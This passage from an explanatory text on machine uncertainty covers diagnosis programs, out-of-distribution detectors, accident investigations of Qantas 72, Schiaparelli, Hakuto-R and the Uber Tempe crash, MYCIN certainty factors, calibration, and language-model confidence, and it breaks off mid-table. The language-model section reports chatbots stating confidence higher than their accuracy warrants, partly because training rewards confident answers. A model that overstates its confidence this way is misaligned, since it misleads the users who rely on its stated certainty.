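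The Dutch rules left 59% of the Warsaw patients unclassified, compared with 13% in Rotterdam, where their developers had tested them. The network with Rotterdam numbers left just as many Warsaw patients unclassified (third row) and was wrong slightly less often, so this problem in an unfamiliar hospital is not limited to rules. The false reports described earlier came from using the network with Warsaw numbers on Rotterdam patients, and affected 34% of those without the disease.

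The higher starting probability in the Warsaw numbers is probably part of the reason. Suppose a patient's symptoms are three times as likely with the disease as without it. With Warsaw's starting probability of 40%, the symptoms raise the probability to 67%, and the program reports the disease. With Rotterdam's 8%, they raise it only to about 21%, which is below the threshold for reporting it.

Forced belief may also have contributed. The two hospitals' records shared only two diseases, so many of the Rotterdam patients may have had disorders that the Warsaw network did not include, and primary biliary cirrhosis may have been the least bad match. The 50% threshold offers little protection against this. In the earlier example, the worn bearing had a probability of 99.9%, well above the threshold.

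The threshold also makes the figures in the last column only partly comparable. The rules leave a patient unclassified when none of them matches, but whether the network does so depends on the threshold the researchers chose. They noted that in practice the right threshold depends on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. A lower threshold would have left fewer patients unclassified but produced more false reports.

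The researchers also treated every missing value as "absent", which removes HEPAR-RB's distinction between a sign nobody found and a sign nobody looked for. Both programs could use only the 46 findings they had in common, while HEPAR-RB was built around 118 variables. And only 15 of the Rotterdam patients had the disease, so the difference between 73% and 80% is a single patient. (The paper's discussion says that 35% of Warsaw patients remained unclassified by the rules and 2% by the network, but its tables show that those figures roughly fit only the patients with the disease.)

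### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A learned classifier must choose among fixed answers, as the two-fault pump program does. If its developers trained it only on cats and dogs, its probabilities for "cat" and "dog" add up to one even for a picture of an aeroplane. Researchers have therefore built many detectors for unfamiliar inputs, which they call "out-of-distribution". These detectors score how unfamiliar each input is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

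Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the two most common types of detector have a basic flaw. One type relies on the classifier's confidence and flags an image as unfamiliar when no label gets a high probability. But a classifier may be confident about an aeroplane because it happens to have a feature that separates dogs from cats. When the researchers set confidence-based detectors for 14 image classifiers to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. On pictures of striped textures, the detectors did about as well as chance.

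These detectors also raise false alarms. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects and could correctly have several labels. The classifier splits its probability among those labels, even though its training data included plenty of similar photographs.

The other type measures how far an input lies from the training examples, using the features the classifier has learned. This fails if the classifier's training did not require it to learn the features that would reveal the difference. In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Given one image of a dog and one from a familiar class, the detector scored the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%.

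Developers can add an "anything else" class and train the classifier on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else" because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. The examples have to resemble the cases that developers did not foresee, which is the same difficulty as with the third likelihood.

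In most of Li and colleagues' tests, training a classifier to be unsure about unusual images improved its detection of unfamiliar ones. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, for example through noise. For a scan from a different hospital's machine, a correct diagnosis is usually more useful than a warning that the scan is unfamiliar, so Li and colleagues want developers to decide which of the two they need. Detection improves with larger models and more varied training data, but slowly. Even the largest model tested lacked some of the features needed to separate the hardest unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

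No single detector is best in every case. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the best choice depended on the type of network and on how different the new images were. They also cite a test of 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier, where no detector was best for every version. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 detectors on tissue slides, endoscopy images and brain scans, and concluded that the ones that did best on everyday photographs are likely to be a poor choice for medical images.

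Measurements of the classifier can guide the choice of detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a program to recommend a shortlist of detectors from these measurements alone, without any unfamiliar images. When they applied it to a type of network absent from its training, the best detector on its shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single detector and the ideal choice. A user would still have to choose from the shortlist.

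Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods designed to find unfamiliar inputs are generally weaker at finding a model's own mistakes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier got their best results at finding such mistakes with simple scores based on the classifier's probabilities. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the same kind of score missed most of the unfamiliar images. A hospital that wants warnings of both unfamiliar scans and doubtful diagnoses may therefore need two detectors, and would have to test them on its own images.

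## Failures in service: what investigations found

Researchers who test detectors of unfamiliar inputs choose those inputs themselves, but systems in service meet inputs that nobody chose. After an accident, investigators often have enough recorded data to work out what the software computed second by second. They have done this for an airliner over the Indian Ocean, a Mars lander, a Moon lander and a self-driving test car in Arizona. In all four cases, the software largely did what its designers had specified.

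### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the dive to a rule for filtering out bad sensor readings.

The readings gave the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep the wing loses lift, so the A330's flight computers push the nose down when it gets too high. The aircraft measured the angle three times over, with separate sensors and data units, and the computers handled the three readings as follows:

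1. They compared the readings 25 times a second. If all was well, they used the average of readings 1 and 2.
2. If reading 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median of the three, they ignored both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected the unit that had sent it for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were up, they accepted the next average of readings 1 and 2. For that one sample they did not check for a stray reading or apply their usual limit on how fast the value could change.

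For most other measurements the computers used the median, which one bad reading cannot move far. The designers avoided it here because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would then be one of their readings instead of the accurate one from sensor 1.

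Step 4 works if the disturbance has ended after 1.2 seconds or step 3 has removed the faulty unit. About two minutes before the dive, data unit 1 had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, and to label them as valid. The filter dealt with almost all of them. Then two arrived 1.2 seconds apart, and simulations by Airbus reproduced what followed:

- The true angle was about 2.3°. The first spike triggered the hold, and the computers went on using 2.3°.
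- The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
- As the hold ended, unit 1 was sending another spike, of 50.6°. The computers averaged it with the 2.3° from unit 2 and got about 26°.
- Two protections against a steep angle responded. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4° and the other by 6°, which added up to a strong nose-down command.

A median would have stayed at about 2.3°. The spike may have lasted only 0.4 seconds after the hold, but the protections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds because the computers were again limiting how fast the value could change. This limit normally kept false values from having much effect, but here it slowed the return to the true value. The captain's pull on the control stick had no effect until the protections released the elevators.

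The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. More than 60 seated passengers had not fastened their seat belts, and the dive threw almost everyone who was unrestrained to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

Airbus had designed the system to tolerate faults. Each flight computer had two channels that checked each other's results. Separate teams had written the software for the two channels, but they had worked from the same specification, so both versions accepted the second spike. The channels disagreed briefly because they sampled the readings at slightly different moments, so another computer took over. This did not help, because every computer followed the same rule. Computer 1 was in charge during the first dive and computer 2 during the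 second.

Reviews, simulations and tests had all missed the flaw, although the rule was deterministic and the ATSB could draw a simplified version of it as a single flowchart. Airbus introduced the flaw when it rewrote the rule in 1991 and 1992, after flight tests exposed a problem with the original. The safety analysis covered the risk of a false high angle causing a dive, but not the possibility of two short spikes from one unit getting past the filter. Engineers tend to look for design faults by asking how each piece of equipment can fail, and nobody had recorded this type of failure in the data unit before.

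The unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. Investigators never found out what had triggered the failure, and they knew of only three such episodes in 128 million hours of operation.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a written procedure telling crews to switch off a data unit that showed the associated fault message. When another Qantas A330 had the same failure that December, its crew followed a revised version of the procedure and switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings repeatedly jump. It also reviewed how the flight computers on the A320 and A380 handled such data.

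### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. On 19 October 2016 it hit the surface at about 150 metres per second. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), who chaired the inquiry, explains in *EXOMARS 2016* how a sensor that worked correctly led the software to calculate that the lander was below ground.

The lander could not measure its orientation directly during the descent, so the software estimated it by adding up readings from gyroscopes, which measure how fast something is turning. A radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To get the altitude, the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the estimated angle between the axis and the vertical. If the lander hangs straight down, the angle is zero, its cosine is 1, and the altitude equals the distance.

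The calculation went wrong in stages:

1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing about two and a half times a second. For a moment it turned faster than the gyroscope unit could measure, and the unit raised a "saturation" flag.
2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165°, so the software treated the lander as almost upside down.
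3. The swinging died away and the lander descended normally under its parachute. The error remained, because the software only added new movements to the old estimate.
4. The radar came on and worked correctly. But the cosine of 165° is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km became an altitude of about −3.6 km.
5. The software compared the radar data with the altitude and speed it had estimated from the lander's motion sensors. They disagreed for more than five seconds. A written rule then told it to use the radar anyway, since landing without it was impossible.
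6. Another rule released the parachute once the altitude was below a certain limit. A negative altitude met that condition at once.
7. The braking thrusters fired. They were to stop when the lander's energy, calculated from its altitude and speed, fell below a threshold. The large negative altitude satisfied this rule too, and the thrusters shut down after three seconds, the shortest time the software allowed.

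Schiaparelli was then about 3.7 km above the surface. It fell for 34 seconds, during which it switched to the mode intended for use on the ground.

The designers had believed that the saturation flag would last 15 milliseconds. Nobody had measured it when the unit was delivered, and it lasted far longer. At an assumed turn rate of 150° per second, the software would accumulate an error of about 2° in 15 milliseconds, which would hardly have changed the altitude. An error of 165° would take 1.1 seconds. The inquiry thought that with a 15-millisecond flag the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have discovered the other weaknesses.

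One of these was the simulation. The team had followed standard practice and simulated many descents with randomly varied conditions, but every run used the same parachute model. That model left out the way a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speed, so varying the conditions could not reveal the effect. The inquiry found that this pulsing could by itself explain the fast turning. When NASA's engineers simulated the same deployment with their own model, the turning exceeded the gyroscopes' limit in a considerable number of runs.

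The lander's radar also provided evidence that its estimate was wrong. If the lander had been upside down, the radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echo from the ground. But the designers had prepared only for a faulty radar, so when the two sources disagreed, the program did not check whether the orientation was wrong.

Tolker-Nielsen recommended simple checks for the next ExoMars lander, then planned for 2020. For example, the software should reject an altitude that is negative or that drops from 3.7 km to below zero in a second. The lander would still need a way to land after rejecting a bad value, so the inquiry also asked for backup modes. Schiaparelli's radar had several antennas, and the inquiry believed that the software could have used them to work out which way was down and that Schiaparelli might still have landed safely.

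### Hakuto-R

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023, after the lander's software rejected a correct altitude reading. The company's analysis of the flight data attributes the rejection to a filter on altitude measurements, which was meant to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed (ispace, 2023).

On its way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km, and the measured altitude jumped by the same amount. Mehta, in the lunar exploration newsletter *Moon Monday #129*, says the crater was Atlas and the laser rangefinder had measured the change correctly. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the altitude readings from then on.

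Without those readings, it relied on its own estimate of altitude. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, and the estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. At 1 metre per second it would have needed 83 minutes to reach the ground, but it ran out of fuel long before that and fell.

The crater rim was a fixed feature of the landscape and therefore foreseeable. But ispace had changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. The filter may have been reasonable for flatter ground. The company said it would change the software and simulate a wider range of landings before its next two missions. Its explanation fits the sequence of events well, but no independent inquiry has published a check of it.

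Hakuto-R and Schiaparelli both crashed because their software kept an incorrect estimate, even though the altitude sensor was right each time. When the sensor's readings conflicted with the estimated altitude, Schiaparelli's software used them anyway, while Hakuto-R's excluded them. Always using the sensor would therefore not have prevented Schiaparelli's crash. Its software needed to check the lander's estimated orientation, which it had used to convert the radar's distance into an altitude.

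The two accidents also show how hard it is to write a good plausibility check. The ESA inquiry called for software to reject an altitude that changes by several kilometres in a second. Hakuto-R's filter was a similar check, but the height above ground really can change that fast at the edge of a cliff. A negative altitude is easier to rule out, because no landscape can produce one. After a sudden jump, it may be safer to keep monitoring the sensor. A broken rangefinder might send erratic values, whereas a working one that has passed a cliff will keep sending readings that agree with one another and with the lander's speed. Software could use that difference to decide whether to reverse a rejection, although a sensor with a constant error would also pass this test.

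### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the software still failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then forecast the object's movement from its previous positions and the goal assigned to its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow the lane. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, and the software forecast that they would stay where they were. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no set goal either, but the software could forecast a crossing from the person's observed speed if it kept classifying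 them as a pedestrian.

Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. This is what it recorded before the collision:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
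| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, so her earlier positions would have shown clearly that she was crossing. The software discarded those positions each time it changed her classification. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use her movement again, it also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributed to a design that did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

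The software could have avoided much of the damage by keeping a probability for each class. If a new reading had raised the probability of a bicycle from 45% to 55%, the forecast would have shifted slightly instead of starting again. More importantly, the software had no need to discard the object's past positions, which are the same whatever the object turns out to be. The classifier was understandably uncertain about someone walking beside a bicycle in the dark, but the rules that used its answer treated the object as new each time its label changed.

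### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object on the right. At 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. A written rule then delayed any braking for one second. Uber had introduced the delay because the software might often detect dangers that did not exist, and braking suddenly for a false alarm is dangerous. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not warn her that the delay had begun.

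After the second had passed, another rule allowed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay may have mattered less than it seems, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the strongest braking allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the collision speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. The faster build-up that Uber permitted after the crash would have reduced it to about 23 mph. To be reasonably sure of avoiding the collision, the software needed to recognise the danger earlier, which required using the woman's earlier positions.

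The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car just enough for her to get past, and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed.

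The operator, Uber's last safeguard, was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking on the one who remained. The woman who died had crossed in front of an approaching car, and investigators thought methamphetamine might have impaired her judgement.

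Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even if a collision was unavoidable, and kept Volvo's safety systems on. When Uber reran the sensor data through the new version, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result shows that they had fixed this fault but gives little evidence about other faults. Uber also reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

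### Where the faults lay

The accidents fall into five groups, with some overlap. Two earlier cases, Robodebt and the reminder about drugs for smokers, fit the same scheme.

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| A missing rule | Qantas 72: no check on the first value after the hold. Tempe: no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. |
| A false premise | Schiaparelli: the saturation flag lasts 15 milliseconds. Robodebt: people earn the same amount every fortnight. The smoking reminder: anyone who takes varenicline is trying to quit. |
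| An overconfident estimate | Schiaparelli: the orientation. Hakuto-R: the expected altitude. |
| A true reading rejected | Hakuto-R: the drop at the crater rim. |
| The join between an estimate and the rules that use it | Schiaparelli: rules for landing accepted a negative altitude. Tempe: a new class erased the object's history. |

Schiaparelli appears three times because all three faults were necessary for its failure. A correct flag duration would have kept the orientation accurate, and if the software had treated the orientation as uncertain, it could have tried another method. An altitude check would at least have stopped it from releasing the parachute so early. That check would have been by far the easiest to add, and it would have worked whatever had corrupted the estimate. This is a good reason to check values where rules take over from an estimator, even if the designers trust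 the estimator.

Supporters of probabilistic estimation could say that most of these programs were not probabilistic enough, which is a fair point about Schiaparelli and Tempe, where rules treated a single orientation or a single class as certain. If Schiaparelli's software had tracked its uncertainty, that uncertainty could have grown while the gyroscopes were saturated, and a rule could have kept the parachute attached until the altitude was known well enough. But the designers would have had to specify that a saturated reading carries little information, and they might well have left this out because they did not expect saturation during the descent.

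Qantas 72 supports the earlier argument that errors in fixed rules are easy to trace and correct, since the new procedure was in use within days. Being able to read the rules did less to prevent the accidents. Airbus, ESA's contractors and Uber all had access to their own rules beforehand, but none had tested the sequence of inputs that caused its accident.

These investigations don't show how often either kind of system fails, because investigators study accidents and rarely examine the occasions when the same software worked. For example, the data unit that later failed on Qantas 72 had sent similar spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006. The crew received false stall warnings for about half an hour, but the filter kept the spikes from affecting the flight path, and nobody investigated the incident in detail.

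Failures that don't cause a crash, such as the smoking reminder that stopped appearing, are also easy to overlook. Anyone comparing accident reports would therefore find far more failures in aircraft and spacecraft than in hospital software, even if hospital software failed more often.

Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much the system was used. The ATSB had that figure. The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours with only this one dive caused by false data from a single unit. That rate was low enough to meet the certification standard for an event of this severity, but with a single event, the true rate could plausibly be five times higher or many times lower. The estimate also applies only to that version of one filter, which Airbus has since replaced.

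## How far a system's stated confidence can be trusted

Schiaparelli's software attached no measure of uncertainty to its estimate of the lander's orientation, so the landing rules used the estimate as if it were exact. Attaching a number helps only if its users know what the number means, which can be hard to work out, as it was with MYCIN's certainty factors.

### What 0.8 meant in MYCIN

A certainty factor lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the evidence supports a conclusion and negative if it counts against it. When two rules with positive factors x and y supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as

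x + y − xy

If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8. The second rule raises the factor by half the distance from 0.6 to 1.

This 0.8, like the factors it came from, measures a change in belief. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman (2016) expresses that change in terms of Bayes' rule, using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A positive certainty factor equals 1 minus the reciprocal of this ratio, so 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5 and 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios to get 5, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.8.

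So far the two methods agree exactly, but Bayes' rule also needs a starting probability. With a likelihood ratio of 5, a conclusion that started at 1% rises to about 5%, and one that started at 50% rises to 83%. MYCIN would assign both a certainty factor of 0.8. The same conversion gives one high reading from the pump a certainty factor of 0.94, although the probability of a fault is only 15%.

Ranking conclusions by certainty factor can put them in the wrong order. Under the original definition, a positive factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. In an example from Adams (1976), *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, evidence that raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80% to 90% removes half the doubt and gets a factor of 0.5. Evidence that raises another from 20% to 80% removes three quarters of the doubt and gets 0.75, even though the second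 hypothesis is still less probable. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that this definition is inconsistent with MYCIN's formulas for combining factors, and argued for redefining the factors to fit the formulas.

### The hidden assumption

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Suppose a radio station, a television channel and a newspaper all report a disaster, and each report has a factor of 0.5. The formula gives a combined factor of 0.875. If all three copied the same news agency, they amount to one report and the combined factor should stay at 0.5.

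The simple pump estimator also assumed independence, so it would make the same mistake. Its designer can correct this by adding an arrow to the network, but MYCIN's formula applied the assumption to every pair of rules without anyone having to state it. MYCIN's assumption is also harder to satisfy than the usual Bayesian one. Two symptoms may be independent among patients with any one disease, but patients without that disease have a mixture of many others, and in that mixture the symptoms will almost always be related.

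Heckerman's burglar alarm example shows a worse error. Two neighbours phone to say the alarm is ringing, and the rules give burglary a certainty factor of 0.94. The radio then reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Because the earthquake makes it more certain that the alarm rang, the rules raise the factor for burglary to 0.99. In a Bayesian network with Heckerman's probabilities, the calls raise the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to 0.16%, but the earthquake report lowers it to 0.06% because an earthquake could also explain the alarm.

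### The developers' defence

MYCIN's developers knew about many of these problems by 1976. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the project, describes an internal memo of that year with five alternative models, one of which would have used starting probabilities. They did not adopt it, partly because they lacked time but mostly because the program already performed well. Some of them also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more.

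In 1979, two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, tested how much the exact numbers mattered. They rounded every rule's factor from a scale of 1,000 steps between 0 and 1 to a coarser one, then reran the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation.

| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
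| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when MYCIN's certainty factors were limited to 0, 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten treatments stayed the same. The chapter gives several reasons. Chains of rules were short, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so the program rarely had to combine certainty factors. One drug also covers many organisms, so a wrong list of organisms could still lead to the right prescription. Adams agreed that short chains and simple hypotheses probably protected MYCIN from the method's weaknesses, and warned that the method would do less well in many other fields.

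This is a better defense of the treatments than of the numbers. Most certainty factors combined how likely something was with how harmful a mistake would be. For burned patients, the experts gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive and drug-resistant bacterium, so that treatment would cover it. That is sensible medicine, but the resulting factor no longer indicates how likely the infection is. In 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the team, even worried that defining the factors rigorously would invite physicians elsewhere to disagree with them, but without a rigorous definition nobody can check the factors either.

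A later test, run in the 1980s, compared the methods on Pathfinder, a larger program for diagnosing lymph node diseases (Heckerman 2013, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*). Simple Bayesian updating and a method closely related to MYCIN's formula used the same expert's probabilities on 24 cases. Each chose the best available diagnosis, judged by the expert's own probabilities and preferences, in 17 of them. The expert thought the Bayesian probabilities reflected his beliefs more accurately, but the evidence for a real difference was fairly weak (a significance level of 0.07). The study had dropped two cases in which both methods gave every disease a belief of zero.

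### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. To check this, an evaluator groups past answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its share of correct answers.

Suppose that three programs diagnose the same ten pumps. They give identical diagnoses, seven of them right, but state different levels of confidence.

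| Program | Stated confidence | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for five pumps, 60% for the other five | 4 of 5, then 3 of 5 | 0.20 |
| B | 70% for every pump | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| C | 95% for every pump | 7 of 10 | 0.27 |

Programs A and B are perfectly calibrated on these cases, and C is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For program A:

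- Each correct answer at 80% adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the wrong one adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.
- Each correct answer at 60% adds 0.16, and each wrong one adds 0.36.
- The total is 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.00, and dividing by ten gives 0.20.

Program A scores better than B because it also separates the easier pumps from the harder ones, which calibration alone does not measure. Program C scores worse than a program that gave the same diagnoses and always stated 50% confidence, which would score 0.25.

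Ten cases are far too few to test whether a program's stated confidence is accurate. Even if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, a sample of five such answers has only a 41% chance of containing exactly four right ones.

### Calibrated on average, wrong on the new pump

A calibration result applies to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a program diagnoses 1,000 pump faults at 90% confidence and gets 900 right. Twenty of the faults are in a new model of pump, and it gets only two of those right. The program is calibrated overall because it is right about 92% of the time on the familiar pumps, but its 90% confidence is far too high for the new model, where it is right only 10% of the time. If the factory then replaces all its pumps with the new model, the program's stated confidence becomes badly misleading, even though the software has not changed.

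The program also will not necessarily report low confidence on the new pumps, as the earlier near-certain diagnosis of a worn bearing showed.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of attaching a percentage to one answer, a system can give a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, does this for any model that can score possible answers. For a program that chooses among three pump faults, with a target of 90%, the usual version works as follows:

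1. Set aside 99 diagnosed pumps that the developers did not use to build the model.
2. Score each one by how badly the model did. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true fault, so a true fault at 70% scores 0.3.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new pump, list every fault that would score 0.85 or less, which means every fault with a probability of at least 15%.

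If the model gives a new pump an 80% probability of a worn bearing, 12% of a blocked valve and 8% of a leaking seal, the set contains only the worn bearing. If those probabilities are 50%, 38% and 12%, the set contains both the worn bearing and the blocked valve. A larger set means that the model cannot narrow the fault down further.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true fault at least 90% of the time if the new pump comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are low enough for the set to include the true fault. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

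The guarantee depends on the new case resembling the held-out ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that the cases are equally likely to arrive in any order. A new model of pump breaks the assumption, and so does a fault missing from the list, since no set can then contain the right answer.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all cases, so the sets could be wrong for every rare fault and still reach 90%. It is also an average over possible choices of the 99 held-out pumps, and for any particular choice the true rate will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

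### Language models: stated and internal confidence

A user can ask a language model how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research on how reliable the answers are. Early results were mixed. By 2023, researchers had found that base models, trained only to predict text, gave well-calibrated probabilities for the next token. Later training to make models helpful damaged this calibration. The resulting chatbots' stated confidence was more reliable than their token probabilities, but work in 2024 found that it still tended to be too high. One likely cause is that the reward models used to score answers in later training often favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

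Token probabilities are hard to use for longer answers, because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics, trivia and difficult factual questions, using models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters.

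Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to their being trained to predict text. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it had 70% confidence, it could predict text better just by lowering those probabilities, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Training a model to produce preferred answers does not correct its confidence in this way, and many models trained like this were overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and one trained on example answers were better calibrated than the version trained further on people's preferences.

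Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even when many of the 50 attempts disagreed with it. The explanation for good calibration assumes that a model can predict its own answer from the question alone, which is difficult if the answer depends on a long calculation.

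Language models may already contain the information they need to state their confidence more accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was correct. The pattern linked to stated confidence was almost unrelated to the first, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing the same way. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity so that stated confidence followed the first pattern, calibration improved in every model they tested.

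Training can also make stated confidence more reliable. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident mistakes. Most of the remaining errors then came with low stated confidence, and accuracy did not fall. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such training is hindered because models start out stating only a narrow range of confidence values, so they rarely try the others and get no reward for them. Training models beforehand to use a wider range of values improved calibration with all five reward methods tested.

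These results make it hard to argue that language models are inherently overconfident. But they don't establish that a particular chatbot's "90%" is reliable for a particular user's questions, because calibration depends on the mix of questions.

### When language models should decline to answer

Some questions have no right answer for a system to be confident about, because they leave out a necessary fact, rest on a false premise or ask for something nobody knows. AbstentionBench, a widely used test, includes such questions. The version in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) has 8,220 prompts from 20 datasets, and 44.7% of them are unanswerable. A model cannot do well by refusing everything, because the rest can be answered.

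Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested leading commercial and open models on problems with missing information. The models did well on complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the incomplete ones. The researchers then trained two open models further, using data that included incomplete problems. Another language model checked whether the written reasoning identified the missing information, and people reviewed a sample of these judgements.

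| Model | Abstained before training | Identified the gap after training | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
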